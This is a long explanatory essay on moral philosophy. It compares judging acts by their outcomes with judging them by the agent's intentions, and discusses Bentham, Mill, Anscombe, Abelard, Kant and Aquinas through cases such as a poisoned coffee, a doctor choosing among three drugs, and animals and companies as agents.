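# Judging by Outcomes or by Intentions, in People and in Non-Human Agents

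## What can be judged: acts, agents and outcomes

Moral judgment is the practice of calling acts right or wrong and holding people answerable for them. Philosophers, judges and parents have long disagreed over what it should be based on. Some views judge an act by the good and harm it causes. Others hold that what the agent, the one who does the act, was trying to do matters in its own right. These views usually lead to the same judgment, because the results of an act usually match the agent's intentions. The difference becomes important when someone causes harm by accident or fails to carry out a wicked plan. It also matters when the agent is an animal, a company or a machine, whose aims are hard to establish and may not exist.

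A stock example in moral psychology separates what a person believes from what results. Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker and stops to pour them both coffee. She spoons powder from a container near the machine into her co-worker's cup. In *How We Read People's Moral Minds*, Young (2011) explains that Grace believes the container's label, which may be wrong. She may think the powder is sugar or poison, and it may be either. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) varied belief and outcome independently, which gives four cases.

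| Case | Grace believes it is | It is in fact | Verdict from the actual outcome | Verdict from the intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | sugar | sugar | not wrong | not wrong |
| Accident | sugar | poison | wrong | not wrong |
| Failed attempt | poison | sugar | not wrong | wrong |
| Successful harm | poison | poison | wrong | wrong |

The two standards agree about the neutral act and the successful harm but disagree about the accident and the failed attempt. Judged by outcome, the accident is worse, because it caused a death and the failed attempt produced only a cup of sweet coffee. Judged by intention, the failed attempt is worse, because Grace was attempting murder, whereas the accident was an innocent mistake. Adults who read such stories in experiments give more weight to the belief than to the outcome, according to Tsoi and Young (2018), in *Moral reasoning*, but this does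 not settle how people should judge.

### Intention, foresight and motive

The grid cannot separate what Grace expects to happen from what she is aiming at, because it varies her belief and both change with it. A good deal of moral philosophy depends on that distinction.

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham made an early and careful attempt to distinguish the ways an outcome can be intentional. Bentham was a founder of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. His example was William II of England, who died of a wound that Sir Walter Tyrrel gave him on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought he might kill the king, he killed him unintentionally. If he shot at a stag, knowing he was just as likely to kill the king, the killing was "obliquely" intentional, because he would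 have shot even if the king had not been there. The killing was directly intentional if the prospect of the king's death helped lead Tyrrel to shoot, either as a means, such as killing him to rob his body, or as an end in itself, such as killing him out of hatred.

Later usage is mostly narrower than Bentham's. An intention is what an agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. A result that the agent expects but doesn't aim at is a foreseen side effect. The standard modern example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. If the deaths are equally certain and equally many, the pilots differ in what they intend but not in the deaths they cause or expect. Under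 the doctrine of double effect, one may sometimes accept, as a proportionate side effect, a harm that one may not intend.

People can be responsible for side effects they did not intend. The tactical bomber has to answer for the dead civilians even if he had reason enough to bomb, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect warns against reading the doctrine as removing such responsibility. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, came close to denying that people are responsible for side effects at all. In an example of his that Friggieri discusses in *J L Austin on excuses*, a creditor demands his money and so ruins the debtor. Austin held that the creditor ruins the man deliberately but not intentionally, since ruin was never part of his intention, and that he is plainly not responsible for it. Austin seems right that the creditor did not intend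 the ruin, but it does not follow that he is not responsible for it. If the creditor is not to blame, the likelier reason is that the debtor owed him the money.

A motive is the desire or reason that moves someone to pursue an aim. If two people dive in to save a drowning man, one from kindness and the other in hope of a reward, they share an intention but differ in motive. J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill that a motive can make a rescue wrong, as when a tyrant saves his drowning enemy in order to torture him. Mill (1861), in *Utilitarianism*, replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant intends torture, and the rescue is only its first step, so his act is different from the kind rescuer's. Mill wrote that the morality of an act depends "entirely upon the intention", while a motive that makes no difference to the act bears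 only on our opinion of the agent. This is a surprising claim from someone whose theory is about consequences, and it suggests that the two kinds of view are closer than the grid makes them look. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, did not accept so clean a line between motive and intention. She argued that "motive" is a wider notion than "intention", that popular speech does not separate them sharply, and that a motive is not a cause of action.

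Outcomes also need dividing, into those that actually happen and those the agent could reasonably expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. This definition leaves open which kind of consequences counts. Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who is killed in a freak accident on the road. She acted wrongly if we judge by the actual consequences, but did a good thing if we judge by those she could reasonably expect.

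"Expected" consequences can also mean several things, which the same entry illustrates with a family that eats rotten meat. Bob feeds the meat to his children without noticing the rot, though he would have noticed had he been paying attention, so he did not foresee their illness but could have. Carol notices the rot but serves the meat anyway because she does not want to buy more. She foresees the danger but does not intend the illness, and hopes nobody will get sick. Their son Don feeds the meat to his little sister and knows too little about food to foresee her illness, though it was objectively likely. Consequentialists can base rightness on what the agent foresaw, what the agent could have foreseen, what was likely, or even what the agent intended, and their judgments of Bob, Carol and Don will differ accordingly.

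In the coffee case, Grace should expect a death when the label reads "toxic". A consequentialist who judges by reasonably expected outcomes therefore condemns the failed attempt and clears the accident, as would someone who judges by intention. The grid contrasts intention with *actual* outcomes, so separating intention from expected outcomes requires a case like the two bombers.

### Four questions about one act

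People who argue over whether Grace "did wrong" in the accident are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the act was permissible, whether she is to blame for it, or what it shows about her character, meaning the settled dispositions she will bring to other occasions. Or they may be asking about liability, meaning who must pay for the damage or bear any legal penalty.

Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, used the defences people offer to distinguish permissibility from blame. Someone who has dropped the tea-tray may explain that an emotional storm was about to break out. She is then justifying herself, because she accepts that she did it and claims it was a good thing to do. If she explains instead that there was a wasp, she is offering an excuse, which concedes that it was a bad thing to do but denies that it was fully her doing. Austin added that few excuses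 clear anyone completely, and that the best defence for a broken dish may be clumsiness.

Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, separates the questions further. As Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon holds that an act is permissible if some principle that no one could reasonably reject permits it. Whether the agent took the right considerations into account is a separate question, which bears on criticism of how she decided. A Mafioso who pays for his meal one evening because he feels like showing off acts permissibly, since he owes the money, but he shows his host no respect. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, gives the starker example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. For Scanlon, blame is a response to such facts about an agent's reasons. To blame a friend is to conclude that her reasons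 for acting have impaired the friendship, and to change one's attitude towards her accordingly. It need not involve anger or punishment.

Philosophers disagree about whether an act's permissibility depends on the agent's state of mind. Markoč (2016) argues that intentions may indicate what kind of people we are, or whether we are open to blame, but are never in themselves a reason why we may or may not act. Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, makes the agent's reasons part of justification. Someone who claims to be justified claims that the case for her act was not wholly defeated and that she acted on some undefeated part of it. By that definition, a person who does the right thing for no good reason has no justification, though Scanlon would still call her act permissible.

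A judgment of character covers a longer period than a judgment of blame. A careful nurse who once misreads a label may deserve some blame, but the mistake is weak evidence about her character. Mill thought a motive mattered to our estimate of a person especially when it indicated a habitual disposition likely to lead to further good or harm.

Liability can be separate from these judgments. A guest who breaks a dish through no fault of her own may still owe her host a new one. If the factory kept poison in a container marked "sugar", the factory is the obvious party to compensate the co-worker's family, even though Grace spooned it out. When the law imposes such a duty without requiring proof of intention or carelessness, lawyers call it strict liability.

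One can therefore consistently hold that Grace's accident was an impermissible act because it killed someone, that she is not to blame for it, that it shows nothing about her character, and that the factory must pay. Some utilitarians say something similar about Alice and her bus ticket, and call such cases blameless wrongdoing. Ordinary judgment seems to make some of the same distinctions. In research that Tsoi and Young review, the outcome affects how much punishment people think an agent deserves, but not how wrong they think the act was.

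### Rules, rights and character

Someone who rejects consequentialism need not think that intentions decide anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists rival views, including that morality is about doing one's duty, respecting rights or obeying God, whatever the consequences. Whether someone has done their duty or respected a right may not depend on their intentions. On Scanlon's account, breaking a promise is normally wrong simply because one made it, and the promise-breaker's selfishness is a further criticism.

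Rights work similarly in the case philosophers call Transplant. A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a sixth, who has come in for routine tests, and giving them his organs. Most people find the idea abominable, and one natural explanation is that the sixth man has a right to life. That explanation depends on neither the number of lives saved nor the surgeon's aim. A believer in double effect could reach the same verdict because the surgeon would be killing the man as a means, so you can't tell from a person's verdict on Transplant which theory they hold. A strict believer in rights might even agree with the outcome standard about the coffee, and say that Grace infringed her co-worker's right not to be poisoned, even though she was innocent. A person can therefore reject double effect without being a consequentialist, and many of its critics do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia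 of Philosophy entry.

The central question in virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, is what a person of good character would do. On this view, an act is fully admirable only when it comes from a stable trait such as honesty or courage. Such a trait differs from an intention, which may concern only a single evening. The Mafioso intends to pay his bill and does, but he lacks the honesty that would lead him to pay on nights when he does not feel like it.

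### Non-human agents

A non-human agent is an animal, organisation or machine that acts in the world and is not an individual human being. Examples include a guard dog, an oil company and a factory robot. "Acts" here means only that the agent does something that changes what happens, as when the dog bites, the company drills or the robot welds. Acting in this sense does not require intentions, and whether any of these agents has them is contested.

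Whether a thing has intentions matters for outcome-based accounts as well as intention-based ones. Bentham held that if an act is not intentional in at least its first stage, "it is no act of yours". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise suggests that "actions" in consequentialism should normally mean intentional ones, as opposed to hiccups and small twitches. On that reading, a consequentialist cannot say that a thing without intentions acted wrongly, but she can still say that what happened was bad and that somebody ought to prevent a repeat.

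Philosophers call a being that can do wrong a "moral agent" and a being that others can wrong a "moral patient". A being can be one without being the other, so evidence that it can suffer is not evidence that it can be at fault. A healthy adult is both. A newborn baby is only a patient, and most people would probably say the same of a dog. A company may be only an agent, since it can break its contracts and pollute a river, but it is doubtful that the company itself, as distinct from its staff and owners, can suffer. The classic utilitarians counted the pleasures and pains of all sentient beings, so they would count a dog's pain whether or not a dog can do wrong.

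A dog in Grace's place might bump a shelf and knock powder into the cup. If the dog has no belief about the powder, it cannot make a failed attempt, and its accidents do not differ from its successful harms. Only two of the original four cases remain, a cup with poison and a cup without, and they differ only in outcome.

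## Judging acts by their consequences

Consequentialists hold that only outcomes matter to whether a person's act is right. The simplest form of their view is act consequentialism. Eggleston (2017), in *Mill's Moral Standard*, states the utilitarian version: an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would have produced more overall happiness. Replacing "happiness" with "good" makes the definition cover other consequentialists as well. If V(a) is the total good minus the total bad that follows when the agent does a, then a is right exactly when V(a) ≥ V(b) for every alternative b open to her.

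The test compares an act with the alternatives open to the agent. An act that causes suffering is right if every alternative would have caused more, and an act that does much good is wrong if the agent could have done better. The test does not define what is good. Utilitarians counted pleasure, and later consequentialists added knowledge, beauty and friendship.

Judging acts by their consequences also leaves open how far consequences reach. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism, someone gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on them reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death with one. Traditional consequentialists count his death among the consequences of the gift, because he would not have died without it. One could instead stop counting, as the law does, where another person's voluntary act or a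 freak coincidence intervenes, but the entry's author knows of nobody who has worked this idea out.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The theory has two main versions. On the actual-outcome version, the right act is the one that would turn out best. On the expected-outcome version, the right act is the one with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products.

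Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, used a medical case to separate actual from expected consequences. Mason (2013) quotes it in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A is very likely to relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson gave no figures, but suppose that leaving John untreated is worth 0, relief 50, a complete cure 100 and his death −10,000. Suppose also that A is certain to bring relief and that B is in fact the cure.

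| Drug | What it would in fact do | Actual value | Expected value, given what Jill knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | relieve the complaint | 50 | 50 |
| B | cure it | 100 | ½ × 100 + ½ × (−10,000) = −4,950 |
| C | kill John | −10,000 | ½ × 100 + ½ × (−10,000) = −4,950 |

Jill ought to prescribe B if we judge by actual outcomes, and A if we judge by expected outcomes. The exact figures hardly matter to the second verdict. If relief is worth half as much as a cure, A has the higher expected value as long as John's death is any worse than leaving his skin untreated. Expected outcomes therefore favor a drug that Jill knows is not the best, since either B or C is certain to be better. Choosing the drug most likely to be best would not help her, because A has no chance of being best and B and C each have a one-half chance. She would have to pick B or C at random, with a one-half chance of killing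 John.

Jackson thought it obvious that Jill should prescribe A. But Mason reports that the philosopher Fred Feldman, considering a similar case, insisted that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would actually be best. Someone who holds this view can soften it by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a comparison with investing, where total return determines how good an investment is, but buying an index fund may still be the sensible method. Similarly, Jill might be sensible to follow a cautious method that leads her to A, although B would have been the right act. A drawback of this reply is that a conscientious doctor will sometimes have to do what she knows to be wrong.

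Mason accepts that people use "right" in both ways. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may well say that B would have been the right one, while her patient says she did the right thing by playing safe. Mason still argues that expected outcomes give the better account of moral rightness. On her account, rightness depends on the beliefs, probabilities and understanding of value that a reasonable agent would have. Jackson used the agent's actual beliefs, but Mason objects that those could be crazy. She does not rely on the common claim that expected outcomes give the agent more guidance, because what a reasonable person would do with the evidence may not help someone less reasonable.

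On the expected-outcome version, whether an act is right therefore depends partly on the information the agent had, or should have had, but not on her aims. If Jill prescribes A only because the manufacturer pays her a commission, John's prospects are the same as if she prescribed it out of concern for him.

### Why utilitarians set motives aside

Jane tells the police where a fugitive is hiding because she wants revenge on him. Anita, in the same position, does it out of public spirit. Some people feel that Jane acts wrongly and Anita rightly. Sverdlik, who gives this example in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, finds that the leading utilitarians from Bentham onwards all tended to disagree, holding that both women do the right thing if informing has the best results.

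Bentham, who discussed motives at the greatest length, thought of a motive as the pleasure that accompanies the prospect of acting. Since pleasure is good, he concluded that no kind of motive is bad in itself. Motives are good or bad only through their effects, and any kind of motive can have good or bad effects. The wish to stay alive may lead one person to kill and another to save a life, and a man who wants to please God will do very different things depending on what he believes God wants. Bentham did rank motives by their usual effects, with goodwill at the top and revenge near the bottom, but he pointed out that a prosecution is often useful even when it is brought out of spite. He also thought that cruelty for the sake of one's father or son deserved as much punishment as cruelty for one's own sake.

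The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin (not J. L. Austin, who wrote on excuses) held that general happiness is the standard of conduct but need not be its motive, a distinction later utilitarians relied on. A labourer who digs to earn money adds to society's wealth without thinking about society. Love contributes a great deal to human happiness, but no sound utilitarian, Austin wrote in 1832, ever held that a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to the common weal". He added that people who tried to serve everyone's interests would often fail, because most people understand the interests of others poorly.

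Mill wrote that someone who saves a drowning man does right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment, and that someone who betrays a trusting friend does wrong even if he means to help another friend to whom he owes more. Henry Sidgwick, another classical utilitarian, likewise held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that universal happiness can be the standard without universal benevolence being the only right motive. He noted that a benefit conferred without affection has "something harsh and dry" about it, but he seems to have thought this was a matter of virtue rather than rightness.

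None of them fully explained why a motive could not matter, but Sverdlik reconstructs an argument that he tentatively attributes to Mill. The rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, which come after it. A motive is one of the act's causes, so it comes before the act. Two rescuers who pull two equally grateful people out of a river therefore do equally well, whatever their motives.

### Mill's footnote on intention

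Mill complicated this position in a footnote he added to later editions in reply to Davies about the tyrant. He still held that motives don't affect the morality of an act, but he said that its morality depends on the intention, which he defined as what the agent wills to do. An intention comes before the consequences just as a motive does, so the argument from causes ought to exclude both.

Eggleston removes the difficulty by reading Mill as a utilitarian who judges acts by their intended consequences. Mill's best-known formula is that acts are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and the word "tend" leaves room for this reading. Eggleston finds the same view in Mill's comments on his father's example of a doctor who gives a patient a drug that unexpectedly proves fatal. The reading is awkward if "intended" covers only what the agent aims at, because Carol, who served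 her children meat she knew was rotten, did not aim to make them ill. But Mill may have used the word as broadly as Bentham, who counted foreseen results as at least obliquely intentional. If so, Mill's view is close to the expected-outcome version.

Another way to make Mill consistent is to use intention only to identify which act is being judged. Mill did treat the tyrant's rescue as a different act from the kind rescuer's. The act's consequences could then determine the verdict, since a rescue followed by torture has dreadful ones. The two readings give different verdicts if the tyrant drops dead on deck as soon as he has hauled his enemy aboard. He has simply saved a life if we judge by actual consequences, but has done something atrocious if we judge by the ones he intended. The footnote suggests the harsher verdict. A letter Mill wrote in 1872, which Eggleston quotes, is less decisive,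 because in it Mill recommends testing actions by "the natural consequences of the particular action".

It is also unclear where intention ends and motive begins. The tyrant saves a man to torture him, and the paid rescuer saves a man to collect a reward. Both have a further aim, yet Mill treats the first aim as part of the intention and the second as only a motive. His reason was that the tyrant's aim changes what he does, while the hope of payment doesn't. A consequentialist could say more simply that torture does great harm and a reward does almost none. *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (Dancy, 2000) is an entire article on the possible interpretations, and Sverdlik finds the footnote less persuasive than the passage it defends. Mill was perhaps surer of the distinction between intention and motive than of how either fitted his theory.

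### How motives return

G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who rejected the idea that only pleasure is good, unintentionally came close to making motives relevant again to judging acts. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he held that some attitudes are valuable in themselves, including the love of a good result that one expects to bring about. Such attitudes can motivate people to act. But in *Ethics* (1912) he denied that motives affect whether an act is right, arguing that a motive's value cannot change the value of the act's consequences.

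Sverdlik thinks this was a mistake. Choosing an act adds the act itself to the world, along with its effects, so a consequentialist has to count any value the act itself has. He imagines two people who differ only in their motives. Each can either do something that produces 10 units of value or refrain and produce 12. The first person's motive has no value of its own, so that person ought to refrain. The second would act from a motive worth 3 units, which brings the total to 13, so that person ought to act. Sverdlik finds theories that give motives this kind of value less plausible than those that don't, so he also looks for a case that relies on no value except happiness.

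He first argues that a motive continues to shape an act after it begins, because it sets a goal and the agent adjusts what she does to reach it. A person who kills for revenge may leave the victim's wallet, which a robber would take. If a man kissed his mistress for the sake of the common good, she would probably notice. People also care why others treat them as they do, partly because the reason is evidence of how those others will behave next time.

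Sverdlik's main example is a pair of grandchildren deciding whether to visit their grandmother. One enjoys playing cards with her and would go for that reason. The other dislikes the visits and would go only out of duty, which she tries but fails to hide.

| | Grandchild's happiness | Grandmother's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grandchild visits for the card games | 10 | 10 | 20 |
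| First grandchild stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Second grandchild visits from duty | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Second grandchild stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The first grandchild ought to visit and the second ought not to, although Sverdlik suggests that the second might owe her grandmother an appreciative card. He does not think such cases are common. They arise in personal relationships, where a gesture is worth little without the feeling behind it. He does not dispute Mill's verdict on the paid rescuer.

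The example doesn't isolate motive, because the second grandchild dislikes the visits and shows it, which would spoil the afternoon whatever her reason for coming. A better test would compare two identical favours, one done from affection and one from self-interest, where the recipient knows which is which and is happier about the first. The difference then comes from the motive, or at least from what the recipient believes about it. On this account a motive matters only through its effects, so if the self-interested friend hides hers well enough, the two favours may have the same effects and be equally right.

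In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) judged motives directly, by the happiness that comes from having them, and argued that the most useful motives don't always lead to the most useful acts. His example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time, who stays all day instead of just the morning as planned. He will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. By the time he is studying the carvings on the choir screen, he is enjoying himself only mildly and would be happier on balance if he left, so staying is wrong by act-utilitarian standards. But if Jack had cared enough about maximising happiness to leave on time, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral less, so his motives are the best ones to have even though they lead him to act wrongly.

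The day's enjoyment cannot justify Jack's time at the screen, because lingering there did not cause the enjoyment; his enthusiasm caused both. Adams considers another defense, in which Jack was once an over-conscientious utilitarian and trained himself to be more carefree. His lingering might then be an inseparable part of a larger right act, just as nobody says that a man rightly jumped from a burning building but wrongly hit the ground. Adams answers that Jack, unlike the falling man, can walk away from the screen whenever he wants to.

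The conflict is uncomfortable for a utilitarian, who has to call Jack's act wrong while approving of the state of mind that made him indifferent to its being wrong. Adams preferred to resolve it by saying that people have a duty to do something only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would overlook an afternoon at Chartres but probably not shoplifting. On this view, the rightness of acts depends on motives more deeply than it does in Sverdlik's examples, but motives are still judged good or bad by their outcomes. Adams doubted that any purely utilitarian account of motives was correct. A general's bloodthirstiness may occasionally do more good than kindness would have, but most of us would still call it the worse motive.

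### Anscombe's objection

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) held that the differences among the well-known English moral philosophers from Sidgwick to her own day mattered little. She traced their common error to Sidgwick's view that people are as responsible for the results they foresee as for those they intend.

She called the resulting philosophy "consequentialism". According to *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe* (2020), she coined the word as a term of abuse, and its targets soon adopted it with pride. It is disputed whether they also changed its meaning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains her "consequentialism" as treating what a person intends as irrelevant, which is a narrower idea than today's. But she also described it as the view that the right act is the one with the best possible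 consequences, and most consequentialists today would accept that.

Anscombe saw a practical danger in Sidgwick's view. Suppose a judge can prevent a riot by having an innocent man executed. If he refuses, people will die, and he foresees their deaths without aiming at them. On Sidgwick's view, he is as responsible for those deaths as he would be for the execution, so he has to weigh the two, and if the riot is bad enough, he must have the innocent man executed. Anscombe thought that a decent person would rule out the execution before weighing anything. Bennett quotes her in *Whatever the Consequences* as not wanting to argue with anyone who considered it an open question, because "he shows a corrupt mind".

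She also thought Sidgwick's view too lenient. If responsibility depends on foresight, a person can escape blame for the consequences of his most disgraceful acts by arguing that he did not foresee them. *G. E. M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"*, a review of the essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the rule she proposed instead. Under this rule, people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, get no credit for the good ones, and are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions. The rule works only if people can tell good actions from bad without adding up their consequences. Anscombe believed they could, because descriptions such as "theft" or "punishment of the innocent" already identify an act as unjust.

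Consequentialists have good answers to parts of Anscombe's criticism. Her historical account is doubtful. Cremaschi argues in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions* that she did not understand how utilitarianism had developed, and Bentham had already counted foreseen results as obliquely intentional a century before Sidgwick. The charge of leniency holds only against a theory that counts nothing but what the agent actually foresaw. If an act is judged by its actual consequences, a disgraceful act that leads to an unforeseen disaster is still wrong. Nor does a person who should have seen the disaster coming, like Bob with the meat he didn't check, have an excuse under a theory that counts reasonably expected consequences. Moore's work suggests also separating rightness from blame. He pointed out that blaming someone is itself an act, so whether it is right to do so is a different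 question from whether the original act was right.

The case of the innocent man is harder for consequentialists. Some accept that in a sufficiently extreme case the judge should have him executed. Others let the value of an outcome depend on who is evaluating it. A world in which the judge kills can then be worse from his own standpoint, even if an observer would rank it higher, so he may refuse. But this view protects the innocent man by giving special weight to what the judge himself does, and it does not yet distinguish a death the judge intends from one he merely foresees.

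Bennett used a case from obstetrics to argue against the view that killing an innocent human being is always wrong, whatever the consequences. A woman in labour will die unless the surgeon crushes the head of her unborn child. If he doesn't operate, he can deliver the child alive after her death. On the view Bennett opposed, the surgeon must let her die, because operating is killing and not operating isn't. But whichever he chooses, the resulting death is equally certain to him and equally inevitable, and he wants neither death. He crushes the head because that is the only way to get the child out. Bennett argued that whatever difference remains between killing and allowing a death has no moral weight.

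When an audience asked Anscombe about a government that must either execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen-bomb war, she replied that nobody can know in advance that there are only two options, and that officials might pretend to comply and arrange an escape. Bennett answered that anyone who considers the chances of an escape is already weighing consequences, which a believer in absolute prohibitions should not do. This seems right, and it undermines the idea that some acts are beyond discussion, but it does not defend Sidgwick. Bennett granted that it matters morally whether someone acts for the sake of a harm, and claimed only that the surgeon does not do so. A person could give up every absolute prohibition and still think it worse to aim at a death than to foresee one.

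## Judging acts by the agent's intention

Philosophers who think intentions matter to right and wrong disagree about what intentions affect. Peter Abelard, a twelfth-century philosopher, held that only the intention is good or bad and that carrying it out adds nothing. Immanuel Kant separated the moral worth of an act, which depends on why the agent does it, from its rightness. Thomas Aquinas thought the intention helps determine what kind of act the agent is performing, and therefore whether it is permissible. The doctrine of double effect grew out of his account.

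### Abelard on consent

In his *Ethics*, Abelard tried to find the exact point at which a person sins. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard (1079—1142)*, he considered bad inclinations, desire, pleasure, voluntariness, consent and the deed itself, and ruled out all but consent. To consent, in his sense, is to give oneself over to what one intends. He also used "intention" more broadly than most modern philosophers do, to cover the agent's reasons, her beliefs about what the act will do and her view of whether it is right.

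Abelard ruled out the other candidates with examples of innocent people who had them and guilty people who lacked them. A monk chained in a soft bed between two women feels pleasure but does not consent to it, and Abelard asked who would dare to call that a fault. A man who mistakes another woman for his wife has not sinned, because he never consented to adultery. A man who arranges to meet a married woman, and would go through with it, is guilty even if she never turns up. These two men match Grace in the accident and the failed attempt, respectively, and Abelard judged both entirely by what they thought they were doing.

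Abelard's main argument against counting results concerns two men who each have the money and the intention to build shelters for the poor. A thief robs one before he can start, and the other builds his shelters. Abelard wrote that to think the second man morally better is to think that people can become better by being richer, which he called "the height of insanity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard* gives this example and reports his conclusion that deeds are morally indifferent in themselves. In *On Sin*, an extract from the *Ethics*, Abelard compared a deed to the sentence "Socrates is seated", which becomes false when Socrates stands up, although the sentence itself has not changed. Similarly, a man can do the same thing on two occasions and act well on one and badly on the other.

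Abelard's example of the shelters supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. It gives good reason to think that the robbed man deserves as much credit as the man who built his shelters. But the poor have somewhere to sleep only if the shelters are built, and a consequentialist can care about that without thinking any less of the robbed man.

A more familiar objection is that Abelard excuses any sincere fanatic. He accepted much of this. He argued that those who crucified Christ in the belief that God required it were not at fault, and would have been at fault if they had gone against their consciences and refused. This got him into trouble with the Church. But he did not think their sincerity made them good. They had still sinned in act, though not in fault, and a good person must also be right about what God wants. Abelard thought anyone could discover this by reason, using the Golden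 Rule as a test, and he did not excuse ignorance that came from negligence. So although he held that the deed adds nothing to a person's guilt, he still needed a standard for deeds that does not depend on what the agent believes.

Abelard thought only God could see intentions, so he did not expect human courts to follow his theory. In his view, a poor woman who accidentally smothers her baby while trying to keep it warm has done nothing wrong, but a court should still punish her so that other mothers take more care. A utilitarian could give the same reason. Medieval law nevertheless moved towards considering the guilty mind, or mens rea, more closely.

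### Kant on the good will

Kant opened his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Courage and intelligence make a villain more dangerous, and even happiness can make people arrogant. A good will keeps its whole value even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything. Abelard would have agreed that bad luck doesn't reduce this value, but he thought that a good intention expresses love of God and neighbour, whereas Kant thought that a good will acts out of respect for duty.

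Kant illustrated the difference between rightness and moral worth with a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children. If the shopkeeper does this because honesty is good for business, he acts rightly, but his honesty would have moral worth only if he charged fair prices because it was his duty. Kant made the same point about a man who enjoys helping people. The man's kindness deserves praise and encouragement, but it has moral worth only when grief has numbed his sympathy and he still helps because it is his duty.

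Kant chose cases without sympathy because they make it clear that duty is the motive. He was not recommending coldness, though his view can seem cold. In Sverdlik's example of two grandchildren, Kant would find moral worth only in the visit made from duty, although neither that grandchild nor her grandmother enjoys it.

Kant judges whether an act is right by testing the agent's maxim, the principle she is acting on. A maxim usually names an act and its purpose, and sometimes the circumstances. Kant's rule is to act only on a maxim that one could at the same time will as a universal law. Suppose a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. His maxim is roughly "when I am short of money, I will make a false promise in order to get some". If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such a promise, so he could not get money by making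 one. He cannot consistently will both the false promise and a world in which everyone makes it, so he may not make it.

The result depends on the man's purpose, because the conflict is between his getting the money and everyone trying to get it the same way. An actor who speaks the same words on stage acts on a different maxim, which passes the test. The shopkeeper's maxim, "I will charge everyone the same in order to keep my customers," also passes, because all shopkeepers could act on it successfully. His honesty is therefore right even when he is honest for profit. Other maxims fail for a different reason. Kant thought that a world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, but that nobody could will it, since everyone will sometimes need help.

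The test does not require the man to predict whether his own lie would damage trust in lending, which it probably would not. But Kant did count consequences against people who had already done wrong. In a 1797 essay, he argued that if someone lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is, and the lie happens to send him to the right place, the liar is responsible for the death, while someone who told the truth would not be. Anscombe proposed a similar rule about the consequences of bad actions.

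Maxims are also easy to tailor. If the borrower adds his name, the date and the lender's hat to his maxim, everyone could act on it without harming the practice of promising. The usual reply is that he must test the maxim he is really acting on, and these details have nothing to do with why he is lying. This is a good reply, but it makes the verdict depend on a fact about his mind, and Kant doubted that people can ever be sure of their deepest motives.

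### Aquinas on kinds of act

Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, gave the deed itself more weight than Abelard had. Murphy's *The Principle of Double Effect* (2013) traces back to him the view that the morality of an act depends on its object, its end and its circumstances. The object is what the agent is trying to do, the end is her further goal in doing it, and the circumstances include the consequences. An act with a bad object is wrong even if its end is good, as when someone steals in order to give to the poor.

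Intention is part of an act's object as well as its end, because nobody could tell what kind of act it was without knowing the intention. Aquinas wrote that "moral acts take their species according to what is intended", where "species" means the kind to which an act belongs. Moschella (2023) puts this line at the centre of her account in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. An act's kind matters a great deal to someone who believes, as Aquinas did, that some kinds of act are always wrong.

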